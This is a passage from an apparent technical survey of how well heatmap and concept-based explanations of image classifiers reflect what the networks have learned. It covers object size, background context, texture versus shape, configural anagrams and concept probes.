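Some classes have high accuracy but low object scores. The X-ray network was very good at detecting support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUROC of 0.969. AUROC measures how well the probabilities separate pictures with and without the target, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the heatmap's highest point was on the device in only 35.5% of cases, whereas radiologists asked to mark a single point on the device hit it more than 90% of the time. Many of these devices are thin, so a coarse heatmap will often miss them.

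In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), networks classified brain tumours in MRI scans. They were right on more than 94% of the pituitary tumours, but the Grad-CAM peak was on the tumour in fewer than 13% of the scans, and less than 6% of the heatmap's total lay there. The paper notes that this doesn't establish whether the networks used anything outside the tumour. They may have done so, because the pituitary gland sits at the base of the brain and scans that show it may have recognisable surroundings. Or the heatmaps may have been too coarse or wrong. Deciding between these explanations would require covering the tumours and running the networks again.

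*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports a similar case for pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. The networks classified the X-rays reasonably well, even though their heatmaps had almost no overlap with the annotated regions. A network could do this by recognising the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, which would be useless for finding untreated patients. It could also be using a legitimate sign outside the annotated region. The class-level scores are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show which features the network is using.

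### How object size can create the correlation

Suppose a classifier sees 200 photographs of ships, half with a large ship and half with a small one. Within each group, half the photographs have a relevance mass 0.05 above the group's average and the other half 0.05 below it, and this difference is unrelated to whether the classifier is right.

| Ships | Pictures | Right | Wrong | Average relevance mass when right | Average relevance mass when wrong |
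|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Small | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All | 200 | 150 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The correlation between relevance mass and a right answer is 0.34 over all 200 pictures, but exactly zero among the large ships alone and among the small ships alone. Right answers have a higher average relevance mass only because 90 of those 150 pictures show large ships, compared with 10 of the 50 wrong ones. A user who rejected every answer with a low relevance mass would mostly be rejecting small ships, and could do that more easily by measuring the ships.

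Size has a real effect on accuracy as well. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut rectangular boxes containing the objects out of ImageNet photographs, shrank them to three sizes and pasted them into the middle of 224 by 224 pixel backgrounds. They had removed the original objects from these backgrounds and filled the holes. A standard ResNet-50 gave these results:

| Size of the pasted box | Share of the picture | Accuracy on its original background | Accuracy on a random background | Difference |
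|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 6% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 29.9 points |
| 84 × 84 | 14% | 56.5% | 28.4% | 28.0 points |
| 112 × 112 | 25% | 65.9% | 46.6% | 19.3 points |

Changing the background reduced the network's accuracy by more than three quarters when the boxes were smallest and by less than a third when they were largest. Small objects therefore lower accuracy and also make the network depend more on context. Grouping pictures by object size will remove the part of the correlation that comes from size, including the part that reflects a real change in how much the network relies on the object. Both the pooled result and the result within size groups are worth publishing, since only the pooled result includes the effect of size.

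Classes also differ in the size of their objects. Fatima and colleagues removed the objects from ImageNet's test pictures and found that another network still gave the right label more often for classes whose objects tend to be small and off-centre. The correlation was rather weak, as expected, since classes also differ in how hard they are to recognise.

### Checkpoints

An object score can change during training while accuracy stays the same. Nguyen, Oberföll and Färber (2020) introduced ObAlEx in *Right for the Right Reasons*. ObAlEx is relevance mass calculated after rescaling the heatmap to run from 0 to 1. They trained a new output layer for VGG16, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, using 3,000 photographs of dogs and cats. After ten rounds, they let other layers change too and trained for ten more.

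When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the last two blocks of convolutional layers, accuracy hardly changed but ObAlEx rose. It ended higher than when they retrained only the last dense layers, which combine the features from the convolutional layers. This was true for heatmaps from occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM. They conclude that the additional training improved the network in a way that accuracy didn't reflect.

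That may be right, but the network's loss, the quantity that training is meant to minimise, was falling at the same time. Loss depends on how much probability the network gives to the right label. If the probability of "dog" goes from 0.70 to 0.95 for a picture of a dog, accuracy doesn't change but the loss falls. So the object score rose as the loss improved, while accuracy, a coarser measure, stayed flat. Nguyen and colleagues didn't alter the backgrounds of the test pictures in this experiment. Doing so would have shown whether the network had come to depend less on context.

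The trend's direction also depends on the type of network and the measure. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) examined VGG16, ResNet50 and the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-T using Grad-CAM and CRAFT, a method that explains an answer through visual patterns that recur across pictures. The explanations for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T generally became more faithful as accuracy rose, while those for VGG16 were less faithful and less stable.

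### Models

Several studies compare finished networks, and their results conflict. The largest ones compare heatmaps with the parts of a picture that people consider important. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, took their human data mainly from ClickMe, an online game in which a player reveals parts of a photograph until a network recognises the object. The pixels that players click most often form a human importance map. For 84 networks trained on ImageNet, the researchers calculated

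$$\text{alignment}=\frac{\text{average rank correlation between network and human maps}}{\text{average rank correlation between two groups of humans}}$$

Each alignment score was divided by 0.66, the agreement between people, so a network that matched people as well as they match one another would score 100%. DenseNet121 scored highest, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt, labelled 85.8% of the ImageNet pictures correctly but had an alignment of 22%, about the same as a network that labelled 63% correctly.

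A simple baseline shows how low these scores are. Fel and colleagues averaged all the human maps into one, which mostly highlights the centre, and compared this average with the human map for each picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than the average map.

Human importance maps mark much smaller areas than object masks. The players picked out animals' faces and the spade of a shovel, so a network that used a dog's whole body would score lower. The network's heatmaps were plain gradients, which did poorly at finding the right object in the tests by Kim and colleagues. If gradients are noisier in the newer networks, alignment could fall without any change in which parts of the image the networks use.

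A second experiment by Fel and colleagues doesn't have this weakness, because it needs no heatmaps of the networks. They showed 199 people pictures that revealed between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether there was an animal. The networks got the same pictures. The more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the less its results resembled the human ones as more pixels appeared. This makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to the gradients. The researchers suggest that some of the newer networks' accuracy may come from shortcuts in ImageNet, though they also think these networks may simply have become better than people.

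In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) repeated the heatmap comparison with more networks and with smoothed gradients. Alignment rose with accuracy up to a turning point, then fell as accuracy increased further. The network at the turning point had undergone adversarial training. The correlation would therefore be positive in a study of only the less accurate networks and negative in a study of only the more accurate ones.

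Adversarially trained ResNets, however, had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity in the tests by Moayeri and colleagues. The two studies used different pictures and not all the same networks, but it seems that a network can have unusually human-looking heatmaps and still be unusually sensitive to the background. Alignment may therefore not measure how much a network relies on the object.

Accurate networks look better in tests that alter the pictures. Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks are better at classifying from backgrounds alone but depend on backgrounds less when the object is there. This is compatible with the decline in human alignment, because a network might rely more on the dog and less on the grass than earlier networks did, while using the coat's texture where people use the face.

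In some experiments, heatmap scores rise with accuracy. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (Oliveira, Clark and colleagues, 2023) reports a strong correlation between the two in VGG-16 networks. The researchers added three to five artificial lesions, either all round or all irregular, to each MRI scan of a healthy brain, and the networks had to classify the lesions' shape. The researchers varied how many layers they retrained and scored the heatmaps by the share of top pixels that lay on the lesions.

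The design makes a correlation between object scores and accuracy likely. The researchers chose the lesions' shape independently of the brain behind them, so the context doesn't help predict the label, and a network can only become accurate by using the lesions. It may still use nearby tissue to separate a lesion from what is behind it. In ordinary photographs, the context does help predict the label, so a network can improve by using either the object or its context.

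Accuracy didn't account for all the differences in heatmap quality even here. Some networks had first trained on ImageNet photographs and others on MRI scans. The ImageNet group was more accurate, but when Oliveira and colleagues compared networks of similar accuracy, the MRI group had better heatmaps.

*How to Probe* (2025) keeps the layers that extract features fixed and changes only the classifier on top, from one layer to two or three. With photographs of everyday scenes, the larger classifiers generally improved both the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, and the share of the heatmap inside the object's box, though the heatmap results were inconsistent for Grad-CAM. The features were identical in each comparison, so the gain in heatmap share must come from how the classifier combined them or from how the attribution method handled the extra layers.

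Comparisons between different kinds of network are harder to interpret. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* tested eleven networks on three datasets with five attribution methods. The small ResNet-18 often matched or beat the much deeper ResNet-101 at placing its highest heatmap values on the target, and small networks in two other families often matched or beat their larger counterparts.

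*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared classifiers on pictures of faults in silicon wafers. DenseNet121 had the highest F1 score (0.853) but the worst insertion and deletion results, while a small vision transformer had the lowest F1 score (0.747) and the best results on both. Insertion and deletion measure a heatmap's faithfulness to the classifier, not its overlap with an object. The transformer's heatmaps came from Rollout, a method made for transformers, so the result applies to the pairing of network and method and doesn't show that the transformer's decisions were easier to explain.

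### Training sets

Training the same type of network on image collections that differ in only one respect can show what makes it rely more or less on the object. In a simple version of this experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained one VGG16 on Caltech 101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes, and another on copies with the backgrounds replaced by random pixels. The second network had a much higher ObAlEx score but lower accuracy. Its accuracy was probably lower because the first network had learned something useful from the backgrounds, though pictures with random backgrounds also look very unlike ordinary photographs.

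Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, avoided the unnatural backgrounds by rendering the entire image. They made pictures of 82 kinds of German traffic sign with software from an earlier project, *Synset Signset Germany*, which gives each sign realistic dirt, wear and lighting. In three of their six datasets, each sign stands where the German traffic code makes it most likely, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside or a warning about children in a town. In the other three, the surroundings are random. In each group of three, the camera faces the sign directly in one dataset, and its angle varies by a medium amount in another and a large amount in the third. Each dataset has 41,000 training pictures and 49,200 test pictures.

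The researchers trained ConvNeXt-Small, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ResNet50 on each dataset. They then calculated the pixel ratio, the share of the positive attribution that falls on the sign, using Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM. For this they used 16,400 test pictures with typical surroundings and a direct view. The results for networks trained on the direct view were:

| Network | Surroundings in training | Kernel SHAP ratio | Grad-CAM ratio | Accuracy, typical surroundings | Accuracy, random surroundings |
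|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | typical | 0.633 | 0.587 | 99.89% | 99.80% |
| ConvNeXt-Small | random | 0.659 | 0.547 | 99.88% | 99.83% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | typical | 0.619 | 0.687 | 99.86% | 99.75% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | random | 0.637 | 0.815 | 99.85% | 99.80% |
| ResNet50 | typical | 0.731 | 0.904 | 99.83% | 99.74% |
| ResNet50 | random | 0.742 | 0.919 | 99.81% | 99.77% |

Networks trained with typical surroundings had less of their heatmap on the sign in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP and seven of nine with Grad-CAM. The exception with Kernel SHAP was ResNet50 with the largest camera variation. The exceptions with Grad-CAM were ResNet50 with medium camera variation and ConvNeXt-Small with the direct view.

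The same networks were more accurate on test pictures with typical surroundings. A permutation test, which checks how often chance alone would produce such a large difference, gave p = 0.0001. On these pictures, a lower object score went with higher accuracy because the surroundings were a real clue and the networks used it. But on test pictures with random surroundings, the networks trained with random surroundings were more accurate in every pairing.

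Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background isn't necessarily harmful and that whether it is desirable depends on the design context. Their results support this, but the effects are small and the statistics are somewhat weaker than they look. The 54 pairs in the permutation test included both the best and the final checkpoint of each trained network, which are far from independent. The pixel ratios appear to come from one training run per network, so their narrow confidence intervals reflect variation between pictures but not between runs. That matters most for Grad-CAM, whose ratios vary more.

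Of the models in the table, ResNet50 had the highest ratio under both methods and the lowest accuracy. The order of the two ConvNeXt networks depends on the method, which is a reason to give the exact ranking little weight.

Another of their experiments shows that a heatmap can spread into the background for a harmless reason. They trained networks on signs of a single shape, such as only triangles. The share of the heatmap on the sign was 0.03 to 0.08 higher than for networks that had learned all the shapes. To tell a triangle from a circle, a network has to find where the sign ends and the background begins, so it needs pixels on both sides of the edge. With only triangles, the edge is no use. (These networks also had just 25 classes to learn, which may account for some of the change.)

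### Near-perfect accuracy and missing mistakes

All the accuracies in the traffic-sign study are between 99.1% and 99.9%. With 49,200 test pictures, a difference of 0.01 percentage points is about five pictures, and the largest advantage from training with typical surroundings is about 20 pictures. Accuracy this close to 100% has little room to vary, so a weak correlation with the object score may just mean that the test was too easy. Harder pictures would help, as would a finer measure of performance, such as the loss or the gap between the two highest class scores.

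A different problem arises when a study calculates object scores only for the pictures that a network gets right, as Nguyen and colleagues do. They do it to keep wrong answers from skewing the average, but the result can't show whether a low score predicts a mistake. It can also make a weak network look better than a strong one. Take the 200 ships from before, and suppose that a second classifier produces identical heatmaps but recognises only 20 of the small ships:

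| Classifier | Accuracy | Average relevance mass, all pictures | Average relevance mass, right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (90 large and 60 small ships right) | 75% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Second (90 large and 20 small ships right) | 55% | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The second classifier has a better score because its failures on small ships are not counted. Oliveira and colleagues avoid this by using only the 2,371 pictures that all their networks classified correctly, so every network is scored on the same pictures. But these are presumably the easier pictures, so the result may not hold for the rest.

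A study that includes misclassified images has to choose which class's heatmap to score. If the classifier calls a ship a lighthouse, the heatmap for "lighthouse" shows what led to the wrong answer, and the heatmap for "ship" shows what evidence there was for the right one. Either is sensible, but the study has to make the same choice throughout and report it.

### When context is good evidence

A classifier that ignores context throws away information, and sometimes it can't afford to. Let $o$ be what it can see of the object and $c$ the context. If the two are independent once the label is known, and ships and lorries are equally common, then

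$$\frac{P(\text{ship}\mid o,c)}{P(\text{lorry}\mid o,c)}=\frac{P(o\mid\text{ship})}{P(o\mid\text{lorry})}\times\frac{P(c\mid\text{ship})}{P(c\mid\text{lorry})}$$

Suppose fog hides most of the object, and the visible part is twice as likely to belong to a lorry as to a ship. The first ratio is then 1/2. If water is 20 times as likely around a ship as around a lorry, the second ratio is 20 and the product is 10, so "ship" is the better answer. In clear weather the first ratio might be 10,000, and the context would hardly matter: even in a car park, with a second ratio of 1/20, the odds would be 500 to 1 in favour of a ship. The best possible classifier would therefore rely heavily on context in some pictures and very little in others.

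King, Leeds and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, tested this with objects partly hidden behind others. They used two image collections, one of ten grocery products in the cupboard, on the counter and in the refrigerator of a single home, and one of litter outdoors. Their first method trains a separate object detector for each type of scene and uses another network to select which detector to apply. Precision, the share of detections with the right label, rose from 70.3% to 85.5% for the groceries and from 29.7% to 37.9% for the litter.

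The second method keeps one detector and multiplies its score for each product by how often that product occurs in the scene, much as in the formula above. This gained less than a point on the groceries and lost about a point on the litter. It helped more when the detector had trained only on unobstructed products, raising precision from 51.1% to 57.4%. Both collections are small, so the exact gains are uncertain, but context clearly helped with some of these hidden objects.

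Scene context also changed the kind of mistakes the programs made. They tended to confuse products from the same place, such as two items in the refrigerator. These mistakes are usually less serious than mistaking soy milk for a packet of rice, though they may not be for someone with an allergy.

The advantage lasts only as long as products stay where they were. In the grocery photographs, cartons of soy milk appear only in the refrigerator, so the second method gives a carton on the counter a factor of zero. The program will then choose another product if any has a score above zero, however clearly the carton is visible. King and colleagues tested on pictures from the same home, where this rule causes few errors, but it would fail every time in a home where the soy milk is on the counter.

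The foggy ship example has the same weakness. If the classifier is used in a harbour where lorries are as likely as ships to have water around them, the second ratio should be 1, and "lorry" becomes the better answer. A classifier that still uses the old factor of 20 will label the picture "ship". The picture is the same, so the heatmap and object score will not change, but the accuracy will.

Whether context is legitimate evidence depends on where people will use the classifier and how serious a mistake would be. For sorting holiday photographs, relying on the sea is probably fine. A car has to recognise a warning about children even on a country road, where a driver may least expect a child. Such cases are rare in ordinary test data, so they barely affect average accuracy.

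A network can improve on ordinary test data while getting worse on other images. Fatima and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on more heavily altered copies of its pictures. That version was more accurate on standard ImageNet photographs (80.3% against 76.1%) but less accurate when the researchers put a medium-sized object in the corner of an unrelated background (20.0% against 27.4%). A study comparing the two networks' object scores with their accuracy would therefore rank their accuracy in opposite orders depending on which of these image sets it used.

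## When the heatmap is on the object but the object has not been learned

A heatmap's value for a pixel doesn't show which property of the pixel mattered. A pixel on a husky's back has a colour, is part of a patch of fur and may also be on the dog's outline. The dog may also be wearing a harness with a logo. A classifier could use the colour, the fur, the outline or the logo, and its heatmap would be on the dog in each case.

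In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gave a well-known example of how little a heatmap's location can show about what a network has learned. She presented a photograph of a Siberian husky with two almost identical heatmaps from the same network, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the first would probably conclude that the network recognises huskies, but the second looks like equally good evidence for a flute. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) cites Rudin for the point that explanations can mislead people because they are difficult to interpret.

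Heatmaps for two classes can look alike partly because of how software draws them. Suppose the values for "husky" add up to 12 and those for "flute" add up to 0.3, with both spread over the image in the same pattern. Software usually stretches each heatmap to fill the whole colour range, so the two pictures look the same even though the dog contributed 40 times as much to the husky score as to the flute score. Drawing both on one scale would reveal the difference, but it still wouldn't show which features of the dog mattered.

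Contrastive heatmaps go a little further. They answer a question such as "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" by explaining the difference between two scores. For plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, this is a subtraction:

$$h^{A-B}=h^A-h^B$$

A muzzle with a value of 4 for both breeds gets 0 in the contrastive heatmap, while a coat with 3 for "husky" and −1 for "shih-tzu" gets 4. The subtraction has to come before any rescaling.

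The answer depends on the alternative. Elisha and colleagues note that a heatmap on the fur may be meaningful for telling a husky from a shih-tzu but irrelevant to why the picture shows a dog and not a cat. They also propose a faithfulness score for contrastive heatmaps, which blackens the highlighted pixels in steps from 10% to 90% of the picture:

$$\mathrm{CCS}=\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[f_A(x_\alpha)-f_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

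Here $B$ is the class the heatmap supports (husky), $A$ is the alternative (shih-tzu), $f$ gives their probabilities, and $x_\alpha$ is the picture without the top-ranked fraction $\alpha$ of its pixels. AUC is the area under the resulting curve. The score is high if removing the highlighted pixels moves probability from "husky" to "shih-tzu". This is a better test of whether the region separates the two breeds, but a black patch on the coat removes its colour, markings and hair length all at once.

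### Patches, texture and local shape

A network can recognise many objects without combining distant parts of the picture. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge showed this in 2019 with BagNets, convolutional networks that score small squares of the picture separately and pool the results. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports how often three BagNets choose the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels: 41.4% with squares of at most 9 pixels across, 55.1% with 17 pixels and 61.3% with 33 pixels. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 9-pixel square might hold some fur or part of an eye. A BagNet cannot represent how such pieces fit together, but its heatmap for "husky" could still lie entirely on the husky.

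In a related experiment published in 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another, for instance giving a boat the texture of a chair. Networks trained on ImageNet often classified the resulting images by texture, whereas people more often classified them by shape. For years this was the standard evidence that convolutional networks are biased towards texture.

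Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that conclusion. The repainting covered the background as well as the object, so the texture filled more of the picture than the shape did. The textures also included colours and bits of contour. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also point out that a network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues even if it doesn't need that cue to classify ordinary pictures.

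They therefore damaged one kind of information at a time in 800 pictures from 16 everyday categories. To disturb shape, they cut each picture into tiles and shuffled them. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. Twenty people did the same task, with each picture on screen for a fifth of a second. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained:

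| | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The 6 × 6 tiles are about 37 pixels wide, small enough to break up an ear or a wheel. Because shuffling them lowered accuracy the most, Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. The 3 × 3 tiles keep many parts whole but scramble the object, and even the older ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy on them. People did too, which suggests that naming an everyday object rarely requires seeing the overall arrangement of its parts. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the pictures very confidently, so harder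 pictures might give a different result.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may simply destroy more information than smoothing does. They measure the damage with hand-designed features that describe patterns at several scales. Let $J$ be the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is then

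$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to reduce texture, warped them to disturb shape, and compared accuracy at similar levels of damage. If $J$ falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy after blurring than after warping, which suggests that they relied more on texture.

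Matching the damage is sensible, but Jiang and colleagues also changed how they damaged the images. At one representative pair of settings, four of the five networks already did worse with the blur than with the warping (64% against 72% for ResNet-50), so the new alterations may account for much of the disagreement. The blur also harms shape, since a measure of how well edges match the original fell to 0.57 after it, compared with 0.86 after the smoothing filter Burgert and colleagues used. The matching also assumes that the hand-designed features lose information in the same proportions as a network would.

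For now, "texture-biased" describes a network's result on a particular test better than it describes the network. The term isn't always a criticism. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for aerial and satellite images depend heavily on texture and that networks for medical images often depend on colour. The shapes in an image of a field or a stained tissue sample may be no more useful than its texture or colour.

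### The same pieces in a different order

Shuffling the pieces of an ordinary photograph doesn't change the right answer, so a network can do well by ignoring their arrangement. Doshi and colleagues made pictures in which the arrangement determines the answer. They used an image generator to produce sixteen square pieces that form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another, so both pictures contain the same fur-like strokes, colours and fragments of outline.

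Their configural shape score counts a pair only if the network gets both pictures right:

$$\mathrm{CSS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\big]$$

For each of the $N$ pairs, $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures, and $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are their labels. A network that ignores the order of the pieces gives both pictures the same label. Its ordinary accuracy could be 50%, but its configural score would be 0. Random guessing among the nine categories gives an expected configural score of 1 in 81, or 1.2%.

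The three BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, so features along the seams between pieces are evidently not enough to solve the task. A ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Two vision transformers of the same size had similar accuracy on ImageNet but very different configural scores. The one trained on labelled photographs had 76.4% accuracy and a configural score of 23.6%. The other, a SigLIP model trained to match pictures with captions, had 75.0% accuracy and a configural score of 77.8%. Nobody could have predicted the difference in configural score from the models' accuracy, and heatmaps on the object would be compatible with either score.

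Doshi and colleagues then restricted which patches could exchange information in DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels or captions that scored 61.1%. When each patch could exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, the score dropped sharply, especially when they applied the restriction in the middle layers. Allowing exchange only with more distant patches made little difference. The network therefore needed long-range comparisons to solve the puzzles, as one would expect if it used the arrangement.

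Training networks on pictures with misleading textures, a common way to make them favour shape, increased their preference for shape over texture but improved their configural scores little or not at all. A network can come to prefer shape just because it has become worse at using texture. Across the 86 models, reliance on the foreground in ImageNet-9 correlated more strongly with the configural score (0.76) than with the preference for shape (0.32).

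The puzzles look like paintings on a grey background, and models trained on captioned pictures from the web probably had more paintings in their training data than models trained on ImageNet photographs. This may explain some of SigLIP's advantage. Testing every model on ordinary paintings in the same style would help measure the effect. The published scores are all close to multiples of 1/72, which suggests that each is based on 72 pairs. One pair would then change a score by 1.4 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

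### The right region under the wrong name

A segmentation model draws a mask around whatever a user names, which marks location much more definitely than a heatmap does. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an accurate mask means the model has applied the name correctly. They edited photographs but left the target in the same place. In one picture a suitcase has a giraffe's markings, in another a teddy bear sits in the snow, and in a third a cloud is shaped like an aeroplane. Each of the 2,146 pictures comes with a correct phrase, such as "teddy bear", and a misleading one, such as "polar bear". The model should draw a mask for the first phrase and none for the second.

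The table gives the share of misleading phrases for which each system produced a mask anyway:

| System | Misleading surface | Misleading setting | Changed material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3% | 7.9% | 66.3% |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 7.0% | 25.5% | 62.7% |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.3% |
| SAM 3 with checks by GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 12.0% | 29.2% |

SAM 3 accepted 21.2% of the misleading phrases overall, and nearly all of those masks (20.5 percentage points) lay on the edited object. The usual mask-overlap measure would count these as successes. Grounded SAM 2 accepted almost every phrase, so its masks are hardly evidence that the named thing is there. Checking SAM 3's masks with a language model helped most with changed materials but made the results for misleading settings somewhat worse.

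The high failure rate for materials is harder to interpret than the results for surfaces and settings. The misleading phrases for materials include "real airplane" for a cloud and "living dove" for a crystal sculpture. A model that ignores the words "real" and "living" will fail, although many people would call a crystal dove a dove. For surfaces and settings, the misleading label is plainly wrong, as when a painted suitcase is called a giraffe.

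Language models that answer questions about pictures can also find the right location and still give the wrong answer. For these models, researchers often look at attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) used questions about writing in photographs and compared the attention inside the box around the answer with the average for boxes of the same size elsewhere. In most layers of four models, the box around the answer received more attention than average, by about as much when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly.

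In many of these cases, the model's attention was in the right place, but the writing was too small for it to read. When the writing covered less than 0.5% of the picture, LLaVA-1.5 answered 39.4% of the questions correctly. Adding an enlarged crop of the right area raised this to 70.0%.

Small details don't explain every failure. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same attention pattern in several model families. They argue that some models pick up the evidence but fail to use it, partly because associations learned from text override the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports a case consistent with this, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B attends to the legs of three-legged animals but still gives the wrong count. Liu and colleagues improved accuracy without further training by highlighting the regions that the deeper layers attended to.

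But attention weights are weaker evidence than these descriptions can suggest. *ThinkWise* (2026) warns against treating attention as a direct measure of correct perception, because the weights alone don't fully explain what a transformer does. High attention to the legs shows that information could flow from that region, but not that the information included how many legs there were.

### Testing for a concept

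Before we credit a classifier with a concept of a ship, it should recognise ships across poses and settings, reject things that merely resemble ships, and respond to a ship's parts and their arrangement. Each requirement suggests an experiment.

To test pose and setting, one could render 50 ships from 24 directions in four places: open sea, a river, dry dock and a plain studio. This gives 96 pictures per ship and 4,800 in all. The tester should report accuracy for each combination of direction and place, because an average can hide a serious gap. A classifier that is right for 98% of side views at sea but 30% of views from above in dry dock has learned a common view of ships. Background tests would detect only its reliance on the setting, since they usually don't change the pose. The test is more demanding if some directions were rare or absent in the training pictures.

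A near miss is a picture that shares most of the object's usual cues but has a different correct label. For ships, near misses could include an oil platform at sea, a ship-shaped restaurant and a lorry painted with portholes. The classifier must be able to decline the label "ship", and the tester should first set the cut-off for doing so on ordinary pictures. Pairing each ship with a near miss, and counting a pair only when both answers are right, prevents a classifier from scoring well by accepting everything. Suppose the classifier accepts 95% of the ships and wrongly accepts 60% of the near misses. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, it gets both pictures right in 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%, of pairs.

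To test whether a classifier has learned how parts are arranged, one can use pieces that make a ship in one order and something else in another, as Doshi and colleagues did with animals. This is better than cutting up a picture of a ship and putting the funnel under the hull, because people also recognised most of the shuffled pictures, so the answer "ship" would not be a clear mistake. If the model can answer questions, one can also ask it whether the ship is intact. The intact picture should have the same cuts as the shuffled one, so that the model can't use the seams to tell them apart. To test the parts themselves, one can remove or exchange them one at a time, as FunnyBirds does with beaks and wings.

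A network can fail one of these tests and pass the others. A BagNet might classify objects fairly well against a new background but would fail on an anagram. Publishing the three results separately is more informative than combining them into one score for having the concept.

### Looking for the concept inside the network

Testing a classifier on altered pictures is laborious, and the tester has to guess beforehand which cues to separate. Concept-based methods try to identify which cues the network used by examining its internal values.

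Concept Relevance Propagation extends LRP, which passes a score back through the network layer by layer. It keeps only the part of the score that passes through one chosen unit or group of units in a middle layer, which gives a separate heatmap for each unit. It also collects the pictures in which that unit contributed most to the answer. For a husky, one unit might produce a heatmap on the back, with a collection of pictures of grey fur, and another a heatmap on the head, with pictures of pointed ears.

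This indicates what the model responds to as well as where, but a person has to name it. If most of the collected pictures show grey fur in snow, the person might label the unit "fur" when it responds to the snow or to the combination. Changing the fur and the snow separately could check this.

A concept probe starts from the name instead. The tester collects pictures with and without horses, say, runs them through the network and records the values in one layer as a list $z$. A simple classifier then learns weights $v$ and a constant $b$ such that

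$$v\cdot z+b>0$$

when a horse is present. The list $v$ is a direction in the space of internal values, and many researchers treat it as the network's representation of "horse". They often take the probe's accuracy as a sign that this is justified.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it has learned a concept. They trained an ordinary horse probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on more pictures without horses and collected 50 that it mistook for horse pictures. They trained a second probe to detect these false alarms, so none of its training pictures contained a horse. Across 148 concepts in a ResNet-50, the ordinary probes detected their concepts with 81% accuracy and the false-alarm probes with 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

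The two probes also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the "sink" and "toilet" probes. Some similarity is inevitable, because the first probe selected the training pictures for the second. The false alarms may also include cows or donkeys, which share real features with horses, so the surroundings may not explain all of the 74%. But visualisations suggest that context has a large effect. The "car" probe responded to roads and vegetation, and the "building" probe often responded to an upper corner of the picture, perhaps as a sign of an outdoor scene.

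Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained probes to match object masks. These probes picked up less of the background, but the one for "car" seemed to respond to shiny metal. A probe can thus respond to the right part of the image and still represent a texture rather than the object, which is the same problem heatmaps have.

Even a perfect probe shows only that information about horses is available in a layer. The classifier may not use it. One test moves the internal values slightly in the probe's direction and checks whether the score for a class goes up:

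$$S=\nabla y^c(z)\cdot v$$

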